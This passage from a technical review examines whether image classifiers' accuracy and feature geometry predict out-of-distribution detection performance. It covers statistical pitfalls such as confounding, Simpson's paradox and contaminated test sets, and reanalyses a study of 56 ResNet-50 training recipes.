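In the same year as Vaze and colleagues' paper, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues concluded in an appendix to *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) that the correlation between accuracy and detection does not hold in general. They trained WideResNet networks on CIFAR-10 for seven different lengths of time, from 50 to 500 epochs, with three networks for each, and used images of house numbers as OOD data. Accuracy kept rising with longer training, but AUROC fell after 200 epochs. AUROC also varied much more than accuracy between networks trained for the same time.

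This experiment covers one architecture and one far-OOD set, and small changes in accuracy near the top of the range would be hard to link to anything. Tajwar and colleagues' main experiments offer a stronger contrast, although they ran them to compare detectors. They trained a ResNet-34 on all of CIFAR-10 and another on a tenth of it, which gave accuracies of 95.8% and 82.2%. AUROC was as follows:

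| OOD set | MSP, full data | MSP, a tenth | Mahalanobis, full data | Mahalanobis, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 89.7% | 72.7% |
| House numbers | 95.0% | 60.5% | 95.1% | 89.7% |
| Celebrity faces | 74.3% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 90.0% | 74.7% | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 93.2% | 81.2% | 94.9% | 82.0% |

The more accurate network did better in nine of the ten comparisons, so a large difference in accuracy usually went with better detection. But the size of the advantage depended on the OOD set and the detector. With MSP, the advantage was 34.5 points on house numbers, but the less accurate network was slightly ahead on faces. With Mahalanobis distance, the advantage on house numbers was only 5.4 points. These gains may not come from the lower error rate itself, because training on more images changes more than accuracy.

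The most direct contradiction comes from Wang and colleagues (2024), who found a negative correlation between accuracy and the detection of unknown classes on large benchmarks, according to Krumpl and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also examined the effect of training with auxiliary OOD images, which can improve detection but reduce accuracy. For example, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to give uniform outputs on auxiliary images. It detected most of six OOD sets better than an ordinarily trained network did, but classified ID images less accurately. A survey that mixes models trained with and without auxiliary images could therefore find a negative correlation even if accuracy and detection rise together within each group.

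Auxiliary images cannot be the whole explanation. Krumpl and colleagues studied 56 ResNet-50 networks, none optimised for OOD detection, and found that detection performance first rises and then falls as accuracy increases.

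## What correlations across public models can and cannot show

The surveys of accuracy disagree partly because they compared different sets of models, and surveys of feature geometry have the same problem. In the 80-classifier survey, Cook and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between tolerance and a normalizing flow's AUROC on Textures. This result alone does not show whether the correlation would hold for other models or whether tight classes cause the better detection.

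### Sampling error

A different set of 80 models would give a somewhat different correlation. Fisher's transformation puts an interval around it, because the transformed value $z$ is roughly normal with a standard error that depends only on the number of models $n$:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.72$, $z$ is 0.908. With 80 independent models the standard error is 0.114, so the 95% interval for $z$ is $0.908 \pm 1.96 \times 0.114$, or 0.684 to 1.131. Converting the endpoints back with $r = \tanh z$ gives an interval for $r$ of 0.59 to 0.81. Tolerance would then account for between 35% and 66% of the variance in AUROC, with 52% as the best estimate.

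The 80 models are not independent, though. Torchvision groups its classifiers under about 20 architecture names, such as VGG, ResNet and Swin Transformer. Models under one name share code and training data, and often a training recipe, so a second VGG network adds less information than the first. If every family has $m$ models, a rough effective number of models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_T\,\rho_A}$$

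where $\rho_T$ and $\rho_A$ measure how strongly two models of the same family resemble each other in tolerance and in AUROC. With 20 families of four, the 80 models count as about 32 if both values are 0.7, and as 20 if both are 1. Cook and colleagues do not report these values, so 20 is a cautious assumption rather than an estimate. It raises the standard error to 0.243 and widens all four intervals:

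| Correlation in the survey | 80 independent models | Information of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance and AUROC, 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.88 |
| Uniformity and AUROC, −0.68 | −0.78 to −0.54 | −0.86 to −0.34 |
| Uniformity and accuracy, 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.65 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| Tolerance and accuracy, −0.02 | −0.24 to 0.20 | −0.46 to 0.43 |

Even on the cautious assumption, chance alone is unlikely to explain the link between tolerance and texture detection. The link between uniformity and accuracy, half of the trade-off that Cook and colleagues describe, could be almost zero. The near-zero correlation between tolerance and accuracy is weak evidence that tight classes do not reduce accuracy, because the data are also consistent with a moderate correlation in either direction.

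### Architecture as a common cause

Even a narrow interval would not show that tolerance affects detection performance. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for properties used to predict a network's generalization gap, the difference between its error on new images and its error on training images. If a training setting changes both the property and the gap, the two will be correlated even when the property has no effect of its own. Architecture can produce the same kind of correlation in a survey of public models.

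One possible confounder is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative activations to zero and so keeps every cosine between ResNet features at zero or above. Transformer features can have either sign. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists ten highly accurate ImageNet models, and only two of them, a RegNet and a ResNet, have features that are never negative. These two rank seventh and last in accuracy, so rectification may also confound the accuracy correlations.

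ReLU changes tolerance and uniformity without adding any information about classes. If feature vectors have many independent, normally distributed entries with mean zero, two unrelated vectors have a cosine near 0, and ReLU raises it to about $1/\pi$, or 0.32. If two vectors from the same class have a cosine of 0.5, ReLU raises it, and therefore tolerance, to 0.61. Uniformity with 1,000 classes drops from almost 4 to about 2.7. In the survey, high tolerance and low uniformity both correlated with better texture detection. A real ResNet also averages each feature over 49 image positions, which evens out differences between images and raises the cosines further.

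Networks with rectified features might do better on Textures for some unrelated reason. ResNet-50, for example, beat Swin-T there with the flow, but the two differ in their number of features and much else besides ReLU. A partial correlation can test for this. Let $g$ be 1 for networks with rectified features and 0 for the rest. The correlation between tolerance $T$ and AUROC $A$ with $g$ held fixed is

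$$r_{TA\cdot g} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{gT}\,r_{gA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gT}^2)(1-r_{gA}^2)}}$$

Controlling for $g$ would reduce the correlation between tolerance and AUROC from 0.72 to 0.56 if $g$ had a correlation of 0.6 with both, and to about zero if it had a correlation of 0.85 with both. Cook and colleagues report only the overall correlations, so either case is possible.

Rectification can determine whether a detector works at all. The detector ASH-S keeps only the largest features and multiplies them by $e^q$, where $q$ is the sum of all features divided by the sum of the largest ones. If no feature is negative, $q$ is at least 1, but negative features let it take almost any value, which makes the scaling meaningless. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, ASH-S had an AUROC of 89.68% on ResNet-50, but only 32.59% on ConvNeXt-T and 22.68% on ViT-B/16, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In a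 survey that used this detector, almost any property that separates ResNets from newer networks would appear to predict detection performance.

Controlling for ReLU does not remove every shared component. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that small networks with random weights map random inputs to increasingly similar directions as they get deeper. With sigmoid activations, the average cosine similarity reached 0.99 after two layers. The paper found the same effect in three models without a final ReLU. Subtracting the mean feature vector first, as described earlier, removes the shared component regardless of its cause.

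### Trends that reverse within families

Six invented models from two families show how badly a pooled correlation can mislead:

| | Tolerance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 | 97%, 96%, 95% |
| Family B | 0.40, 0.44, 0.48 | 91%, 90%, 89% |

Across all six models the correlation is 0.89, but within each family it is −1. Anyone who used tolerance to choose between two models in family A would always pick the worse one. The rank correlation across all six is still 0.54, so switching to it does not help much.

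Such a reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021), Martin and Mahoney found one among about 150 networks released by the contest's organisers. They fitted a power law to the eigenvalues of each network's weight matrices. In 54 networks trained on house numbers, the exponent fell as test accuracy rose among networks of the same depth, but rose with accuracy when all depths were pooled. The size of the largest eigenvalue showed roughly the opposite pattern. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) describes a similar reversal in language models when the set included networks trained with very large learning rates. In OOD detection, rescaling a single model's features can also produce a pattern opposite to the one between models.

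A within-family correlation guards against this by subtracting each family's mean from the tolerance and AUROC of its members, then correlating the remaining differences. With 80 models in 20 families, the standard error of $z$ rises only from 0.114 to 0.131 if those differences are independent.

Jiang and colleagues built a similar comparison into their design. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, with three values each. They used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. They then computed $\tau$ only among networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results. A measure that tracked depth perfectly but was otherwise random would get 0.362 on the ordinary $\tau$ but only 0.11 on this stricter version.

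Breaking the statistic down by setting also revealed effects that cancel in the overall figure. The Fisher-Rao norm, one of more than 40 measures in the study, had an overall $\tau$ of 0.078, close to chance, but its average $\tau$ was 0.551 for changes in weight decay and −0.553 for changes in depth.

Averages can still hide failures, as Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. For each change of one setting, such as from two layers to three, they counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction, then judged the measure by its worst result. Each measure, including those that did well on average, was wrong every time for at least one change. They also discarded comparisons whose true difference was smaller than the noise between training runs, which left only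 328 of 4,000 changes in width.

A survey of OOD detection could likewise report the result for its worst family. In the invented example, tolerance correctly ranks all nine pairs that mix the families, but none of the six pairs within a family.

Another check is to predict the performance of models left out of the fit, but this only works if we leave out whole families. If we fit a straight line to five of the six invented models and predict the middle one of family B, we get 90.5%, close to its true 90%. If we fit the line to family A alone, we get 103.5% for the same model, which is impossible.

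### Which models a survey includes

A correlation also depends on how much the models vary. Suppose tolerance varied half as much in a subset of the 80-classifier survey, with the relationship otherwise unchanged. By the range-restriction formula used earlier for accuracy, the correlation would fall from 0.72 to 0.46, and tolerance would account for 21% of the variance instead of 52%. Reporting the slope and the typical prediction error in AUROC points also helps, since neither shrinks just because the range does.

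One extreme model can instead create a correlation. If 19 models show no relationship and a twentieth lies five standard deviations above the mean of the others in both tolerance and AUROC, the Pearson correlation is 0.56. The rank correlation is only 0.14, because the twentieth model has the top rank in both lists however far ahead it is.

The choice of models can hide a relationship altogether. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) studies accuracy on shifted data, not detection, but studies of detection face the same problem. Earlier surveys had found that accuracy on ordinary and on shifted test data usually rise together, and had never found one rising as the other fell. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed, froze the features, and retrained the last layer for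 one to ten epochs with ten further seeds, producing 1,000 classifiers for Camelyon17, a standard dataset for testing models under distribution shift. Within nearly every pretrained network, longer retraining raised ordinary accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy on the shifted data. The trade-off was much clearer among another 24,000 classifiers, which were trained to rely on different features from one another.

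They then plotted all ten pretrained networks together, using only the classifiers retrained for ten epochs. The trade-off disappeared, and the points formed the same vertical line that an earlier survey had reported. Public libraries usually offer only one or a few finished checkpoints per network, so surveys of them can also miss the trade-off.

Selecting models on accuracy can also create a correlation. Suppose uniformity and some property that helps detection are independent across all trained networks, and both raise accuracy equally. If only the most accurate 10% are published, the two properties will have a correlation of −0.71 among published models, because a network that is weak in one must be strong in the other to be accurate enough. Selection could therefore contribute to the negative correlation between uniformity and detection in the 80-classifier survey. The effect is probably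 weaker there than in this example, since torchvision still includes old networks with low accuracy. To avoid it, researchers would have to train their own networks and include the inaccurate ones in the analysis.

### Many measures tried on few models

With enough measures, some will correlate with detection by luck. Janiak and colleagues compared 17 measures across 22 transformers. They computed the ten spectral measures on all three covariance matrices, which brings the total to 37 quantities. If 37 independent quantities were unrelated to detection, the strongest correlation with detection would still exceed 0.49 in half of all such surveys.

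The best predictor was the product of two measures, and 37 quantities have 666 possible products. If these products were independent of each other and unrelated to detection performance, the strongest correlation among them would still exceed about 0.64 half the time. The reported rank correlation of 0.85 is well above that, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. Its 95% interval is about 0.66 to 0.94 if the 22 models are independent, but this interval does not account for the search that led to the product. A better test would fix the formula first, then apply it to models released later or to model families that the search never used.

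### Known objects in the OOD test sets

The intervals and controls all take AUROC at face value. But AUROC measures the detection of unfamiliar objects only if the OOD images contain no familiar ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, leaving unclear cases out of the count:

| OOD test set | Images with a known object |
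|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' set | 38.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Vaze and colleagues' Easy set | 53.4% |
| Places | 59.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps with ImageNet, as with the hayfields in Places and ImageNet's "hay" class. In other cases, an image happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class. Many images under "striped" in Textures show zebras, and photographs of table knives often include a plate.

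This contamination penalises good classifiers. For example, a vision transformer recognised oranges in the background of a photograph of a flying fox with high confidence, so the test counted the image as a wrongly accepted OOD input. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct detection. This bias would tend to weaken the correlation between accuracy and detection. It also affects comparisons between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, a test set of animals, plants and fungi, the FPR95 of a vision transformer improved by 25.6% with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2% with Mahalanobis distance.

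For the 80-classifier survey, the figure for Textures has a striking consequence. If a share $c$ of the test images contains known objects, the measured AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\,A_{\text{new}} + c\,A_{\text{known}}$$

where $A_{\text{new}}$ is the AUROC on the truly unfamiliar images and $A_{\text{known}}$ is the AUROC on the contaminated ones. A detector that responded only to unfamiliar objects would have an $A_{\text{known}}$ of about 50%, so with $c = 0.256$ it could reach 87% at most. The flow on ResNet-50 reached 98.20%. Even if it separated every unfamiliar image perfectly, $A_{\text{known}}$ must have been at least 93%.

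The flow therefore flagged texture photographs of zebras nearly as reliably as texture photographs of unfamiliar classes. It must be at least partly detecting the style of the collection, such as close-ups and repeated patterns, and the correlation of 0.72 may reflect that style more than the unfamiliarity of the classes.

Cleaner images remove the contamination, and Bitterwolf and colleagues provide both NINCO and 2,715 checked images from eleven older sets. But no single set covers every kind of unfamiliar input. A ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K did well on NINCO with Mahalanobis distance, yet the same combination classified every plain black, white or grey image as familiar. The vision transformer that did best on NINCO rejected all of those plain images, but it classified 98% of the Galápagos fur seal photographs and 84% of the donut photographs as familiar.

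### Learning the dataset instead of novelty

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of a detector's success can come from recognising a particular OOD collection. Some researchers fit part of a detector on OOD images, then test it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang compared this with a harder test. For each OOD set $t$, they fitted a detector once on half of $t$ and once on the other OOD sets, and both times measured AUROC on the remaining half of $t$. Calling the first result $w(t)$ and the second $h(t)$, they define inflation as the average gap over all sets $\mathcal{T}$:

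$$I = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left(w(t)-h(t)\right)$$

They used 11 public ImageNet classifiers with the five OpenOOD sets, and six architectures that they trained on CIFAR-100, with six OOD sets. The reference is a Mahalanobis-type score that needs no OOD images. Average AUROC was as follows:

| What the fit uses | ImageNet, same OOD set | ImageNet, new OOD set | CIFAR-100, same OOD set | CIFAR-100, new OOD set |
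|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| 13 summary scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| 13 random combinations of features | 69.35% | 58.44% | 75.11% | 54.70% |
| All features, linear fit | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit to all features appeared to outperform the reference by almost ten points, but the gain was only 2.5 points on a new OOD set. On CIFAR-100, the difference went from an apparent gain of almost 14 points to a loss of six.

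The number of fitted parameters does not explain the difference, because the two detectors with 13 inputs have 13 parameters each. Lee and Kang argue that the difference depends on whether the inputs identify which class an image lies near. To test this, they fitted one detector to the distances from an image to all 1,000 class means in their usual order, and another to the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. Both fits also included the squared length of the features. Inflation averaged 8.33 points with unsorted distances and 3.11 with sorted ones, and it was larger with unsorted distances on all 17 architectures.

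Their explanation is geometric. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift from the mean of the ID features to the mean of OOD set $t$, and $\theta_t$ the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other OOD sets. For a linear detector, with AUROC converted to $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, the gap between the two tests is

$$d'_{\text{same}} - d'_{\text{new}} = \|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

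If all OOD sets shift the features in the same direction, the angle is zero and a fit on some sets carries over to others. If texture images shift towards one group of classes and plant images towards another, a fit on one collection mostly captures that collection's direction. Over 274 combinations of inputs and ImageNet backbones, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.973. To rule out an effect of pooling, Lee and Kang also computed the correlation within each backbone, where the median was 0.982.

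They studied fitted detectors, and the flow in the 80-classifier survey was fitted without OOD images. But choosing a geometric measure by how well it predicts AUROC on Textures also fits that choice to Textures. As with detectors, the remedy is to choose the measure on some OOD sets and test it on another. Using OOD data does not always inflate results. When Lee and Kang chose a single constant on the validation set that OpenOOD provides for this purpose, inflation was practically zero on both benchmarks.

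### Using a correlation to choose a model

Suppose the correlation of 0.72 survives all these checks. If tolerance and AUROC are roughly normal, the chance that the model with higher tolerance is also the better detector, for two models drawn at random from the survey, is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives 76%, with a range of 63% to 84% across the interval for 20 models. For models whose tolerance varies half as much, it gives 65%. That is useful for choosing between similar models for the same flow detector when the expected OOD inputs are like those in Textures. Choosing a model for the energy score, or for OOD inputs that are unfamiliar animals, would require a separate correlation.

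The correlation also suggests experiments. If tight classes help, training one architecture in ways that tighten its classes should improve detection. Comparing networks of one architecture, as Krumpl and colleagues do with 56 ResNet-50s, at least rules out ReLU as an explanation. The correlation does not justify raising tolerance by any available means, because in the shared-vector example tolerance rose but detection did not change.

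## A controlled comparison: one architecture, 56 training recipes

Public models usually differ in architecture, training data and training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture and training data fixed by comparing 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1k, each with a different recipe. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network with eight OOD sets. None of the recipes was designed to improve OOD detection.

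One network is the original ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 76.19%. Fifteen others use adversarial training, on images with small perturbations that tend to cause errors. Another 22 vary the augmentation, or how training images are cropped, recoloured or mixed. Seven learned their features by contrastive or self-supervised training, and ten follow modern recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy. The last keeps its spatial filters at their random starting values.

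Five of the OOD sets are the usual OpenOOD ones. Krumpl and colleagues added MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), which they call extreme-OOD, and a set of synthetic images that mimic problems such as a failed sensor.

### What the design controls

Most of the networks come from a collection in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), by Gavrikov and Keuper, who excluded models trained on external data and models whose architecture differed, even if only in the activation function. So ReLU, the number of features, model size and familiarity with ImageNet-21K classes cannot explain differences in detection here.

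Comparing the 56 recipes can show that training matters, but mostly not which change is responsible, because the recipes combine several changes. TorchVision 2, for example, changes the augmentation, the training labels and the way the final weights are computed. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a network for every combination of seven settings, which let them isolate the effect of each one.

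The comparison also has only one network per recipe, so chance differences between training runs count as differences between recipes. One accidental repeat suggests that these chance differences are small. An "adversarial" network trained with a perturbation size of zero is a second ordinary run, and its AUROC, averaged over all detectors and OOD sets, was 88.90%, compared with 89.07% for the baseline.

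Differences between recipes can be much larger, even at equal accuracy:

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix (augmentation) | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| timm A3 (modern recipe) | 77.45% | 79.07% |
| SupCon (contrastive, with labels) | 77.37% | 79.02% |
| timm A1 (modern recipe) | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| timm A1h (modern recipe) | 80.15% | 75.69% |

Only AugMix and one other recipe, AutoAugment, had a higher average AUROC than the baseline.

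### AUROC rises with accuracy, then falls

Krumpl and colleagues found a rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC of 0.38 among models no more accurate than the baseline, −0.082 among models at least as accurate as the baseline, and 0.04 over all models. They report $p \ll 0.001$ for all three.

With 56 models, a correlation of 0.04 cannot be that significant. The usual test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

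For $r = 0.04$ and $n = 56$, the $t$-statistic is 0.29 and $p$ is about 0.77. Counting each combination of the 56 models, 21 detectors and eight OOD sets as a separate observation raises $n$ to 9,408. With the same $r$, $t$ is then 3.9 and $p$ is about 0.0001.

The supplement confirms that Krumpl and colleagues computed the correlations across models, detectors and OOD categories together. The $F$-values in their variance analysis point to the same count. Each $F$ divides the variance per degree of freedom of one factor by that of the residual. The four OOD categories account for 34.22% of the variance with three degrees of freedom, and the residual is 10.62%. If every one of the 9,408 results is a separate observation, the residual has 4,704 degrees of freedom, so

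$$F = \frac{34.22/3}{10.62/4704} \approx 5052$$

The published value is 5,045, and the small gap is due to rounding.

These observations are not independent, because all 168 results for one network depend on the same weights, and several detectors use the same logits in slightly different ways. For a question about training recipes, the sample is at most 56 networks, and possibly 55, since two of the augmentation entries have almost identical figures in every column and could be the same network.

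Pooling all the results also makes the correlations themselves too small. Accuracy is the same for all 168 results of a network, so it can only account for differences between the networks' averages. Those make up 9.69% of the variance. For a Pearson correlation,

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = r_{\text{averages}} \times \sqrt{0.0969} \approx 0.31\, r_{\text{averages}}$$

so even a perfect predictor of a network's average AUROC would have a pooled correlation of only 0.31. Rank correlations follow this formula only loosely, but the supplement lists each network's accuracy and average AUROC, so they are easy to recompute with one observation per network:

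| Networks | Pooled results | One average per network |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Up to the baseline (30) | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Baseline and above (27) | −0.08 | −0.58 |

The rise and the fall are both stronger than Krumpl and colleagues reported, and both remain significant at the 1% level, assuming the networks are independent. The overall correlation is still practically zero.

However, each trend comes mostly from one group of recipes. As adversarial perturbations get larger, accuracy drops from 75.9% to 54.6% and average AUROC from 88.9% to 70.6%. Without the 15 adversarial networks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC up to the baseline accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.42, which is no longer significant with 15 networks left. Above the baseline, removing the ten modern recipes weakens the correlation from −0.58 to −0.14. Krumpl and colleagues likewise found a significant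 correlation in their pooled data only within the adversarial group.

It is therefore safer to conclude that strong adversarial training harms both accuracy and detection, while many modern recipes improve accuracy but harm detection. The comparison gives no evidence that accuracy above 76% is harmful in itself. Earlier surveys could find a positive or a negative correlation between accuracy and detection, depending on how many models of each kind they included.

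### Why a lower error rate adds little

To test whether accurate networks detect better only because they misclassify fewer ID images, Krumpl and colleagues computed AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified ones. Averages for three detectors were as follows:

| Detector | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
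| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

GRAM compares higher-order statistics of an image's activations in many layers, shallow and deep, with those of the training images. Its scores do not depend on whether the classifier labels the image correctly, whereas MSP does not separate misclassified images from OOD ones well.

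If these AUROCs stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9%, the highest in the study, would add about 1.1 points for MSP, 0.2 for nearest neighbour and nothing for GRAM. Changing the recipe often moves the average AUROC by much more, five to fifteen points. The effect also explains little of the rise among the adversarial networks. Given the typical ten-point gap between the two groups of ID images, raising accuracy from 54.6% to 76.2% would add about two points, but average AUROC rose by more than 18.

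AUROC rises and then falls for both groups of images, and the two groups' AUROCs have a rank correlation of 0.87 across the study. The recipes must therefore change how well the scores separate ID from OOD images, not only the number of errors.

### Calibration

Krumpl and colleagues also tested expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Its pooled correlation with AUROC was −0.17, and they called it a poor proxy for detection performance.

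With one average per network, the correlation is −0.56, so calibration predicts average AUROC much better than accuracy does. Of the 36 networks with a calibration error below 4%, 31 have an average AUROC above 85%. Of the other 20, only three do. (The 4% cut-off comes from looking at the same data, so the split would need testing on other networks.)

Poor calibration is probably a sign of certain recipes rather than a cause of bad detection. Dividing all logits by a well-chosen constant can correct much of the calibration error without changing the features, so nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores would stay the same. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and TorchVision 2 both train the network towards softened labels, and they have calibration errors of 20.4% and 41.3%. Some bad detectors are also well calibrated. The network with random filters has a calibration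 error of only 2.9% but an average AUROC of 79.83%.

### The match between recipe and detector

Krumpl and colleagues split the variance in AUROC among the network, the detector, the OOD category and their interactions:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% |
| Network and detector together (interaction) | 21.1% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Three-way interaction | 8.7% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
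| Detector and category together | 5.3% |
| Network and category together | 3.4% |
| Residual | 10.6% |

Network and detector interact, so the better detector depends on the network. For example, with iNaturalist as OOD data, the detector ReAct's FPR95 was about 14 points lower than the largest logit's on the baseline network, but 11 points higher on the TorchVision 2 network.

This interaction accounts for more variance than the main effects of network and detector combined. Some of that variance is noise, because the interaction has 1,100 degrees of freedom that can absorb random differences. At the residual's rate of 0.00226% per degree of freedom, chance would produce about 2.5% of the total variance, which leaves 18.6% for the real interaction. The evidence for the three-way interaction is weaker, because chance alone would produce about 7.5% of the variance, most of the 8.7% that Krumpl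 and colleagues treat as evidence of systematic effects.

The shares also depend on the choice of OOD sets. Excluding the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors do badly, lowers the share for OOD category to about 7% and raises the share for the interaction to about 34%. Differences between networks are often largest on the extreme and synthetic sets, so a recipe that barely affects the detection of unfamiliar animals may strongly affect the detection of handwritten digits.

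### Which detectors hold up

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy score, came first with an average rank of 5.15 out of 21 (95% interval 4.08 to 6.22). GRAM came second with 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). NNGuide, ASH and fDBD also did well, while MSP ranked low.

A Friedman test, which uses one ranking per network and so avoids the inflated sample size, gives $\chi^2 = 467.97$. Dividing by its maximum yields Kendall's coefficient of agreement:

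$$W = \frac{467.97}{56 \times 20} \approx 0.42$$

The measure of agreement would be 1 if every network ranked the detectors in the same order and 0 if there were no agreement. The rankings from two randomly chosen networks have an average correlation of about 0.41, so the ranking from one recipe is only a moderate guide to the ranking for another.

SCALE ranks high on average, but its performance varies widely across networks. SCALE, ASH, ReAct, DICE and GradNorm all have their best or nearly best results on the baseline network, on which researchers usually develop and test detectors. ReAct, for instance, clips unusually large features before computing energy. This works well on the baseline because ID and OOD images produce different activation patterns there, but modern recipes change those patterns. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors' main settings for each network on a validation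 set that included OOD images, so outdated settings don't explain the differences.

GRAM and fDBD, which measures distances to the classifier's decision boundaries, are more consistent. They lose an average of 1.74 and 2.17 points, respectively, compared with the baseline. For heavily regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend GRAM, nearest neighbour or relative Mahalanobis distance.

The fall in average AUROC at high accuracy depends partly on which detectors are averaged. AUROC falls sharply for SCALE and ReAct, barely for GRAM and not at all for KLM, which works on softmax probabilities. A study that included fewer detectors tuned to the baseline would probably find a smaller fall.

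### Compressed features and worse detection

To find out why modern recipes harm many detectors, Krumpl and colleagues examined the features of four networks. Besides the baseline and MixUp, they chose CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes the labels, and TorchVision 2, which combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaged weights. In the table, the FPR95 values are for iNaturalist, and all feature measures are relative to TorchVision 2:

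| | Baseline | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 77.6% | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| FPR95, largest logit | 30.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| FPR95, ReAct | 16.8% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 88.6% |
| Total variance of the features | 4.20 | 2.39 | 1.34 | 1 |
| Average feature length | 2.91 | 2.22 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Share of features near zero | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1 |

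From left to right, accuracy rises, the features shrink and detection gets worse. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that these recipes compress the feature space and make it sparser. This seems to conflict with the 80-classifier survey, in which Cook and colleagues found that more compact features were associated with better detection.

Much of the conflict disappears after accounting for feature length. Cook and colleagues measured features rescaled to unit length, while Krumpl and colleagues used the original ones. Dividing total variance by the square of average length gives a rough measure of how widely the features' directions spread. As a fraction of TorchVision 2's value, this measure is 0.50 for the baseline, 0.48 for MixUp and 0.68 for CutMix. TorchVision 2's feature directions are therefore about twice as spread out as the baseline's, and its participation ratio is also twice as high.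 Its detection is worse, as Cook and colleagues' correlation for uniformity would predict for features with more spread.

The sparsity may contribute to this spread. ResNet features are never negative, so two images whose large features are in different dimensions have a cosine similarity near zero.

With MixUp, the largest logits of ID and OOD images overlap more than with the baseline, and the FPR95 of the largest logit nearly doubled. The spread of directions does not explain this, because it is about the same as the baseline's. Shorter features alone would not explain it either, because halving every feature vector would halve all logits (apart from the biases) and leave the ranking of images unchanged. As in the normal-score model, compact ID features help only if OOD features do not move closer as well. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes a related failure in which training a network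 on a single kind of image suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain.

The choice of detector also matters. Cook and colleagues' flow discards feature length, while the largest-logit and ReAct detectors use it. Krumpl and colleagues did not test a flow, so their results do not show whether these recipes would harm its performance.

They did not measure within-class tightness for the four networks either. Total variance combines the spread within classes and the spread between them, so it could fall because the classes tightened, because their means moved closer together, or both. SupCon's loss explicitly pulls images of the same class together, and its average AUROC is among the lowest in the study. Tight classes may be the reason, but it is hard to say without SupCon's tolerance and its results for each detector.

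### Four vision transformers

To check their results beyond ResNet-50, Krumpl and colleagues tested four ViT-B/16 transformers, again trained only on ImageNet-1k. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets, but their average AUROC was no higher. Nearest neighbour, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM remained fairly reliable, but detectors that reshape the activations did much worse.

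Four models are too few to show whether detection performance among transformers also rises and then falls as accuracy increases. The reshaping detectors may also have performed poorly for a different reason, namely the negative features that degrade ASH-S's performance.

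## Experiments that change the geometry directly

The 56 ResNet-50 recipes changed feature geometry only as a side effect. Other experiments changed it deliberately, either through the training loss or by transforming the features of a trained network. If tight classes or uneven feature lengths affect detection, changing them should also change AUROC or FPR95.

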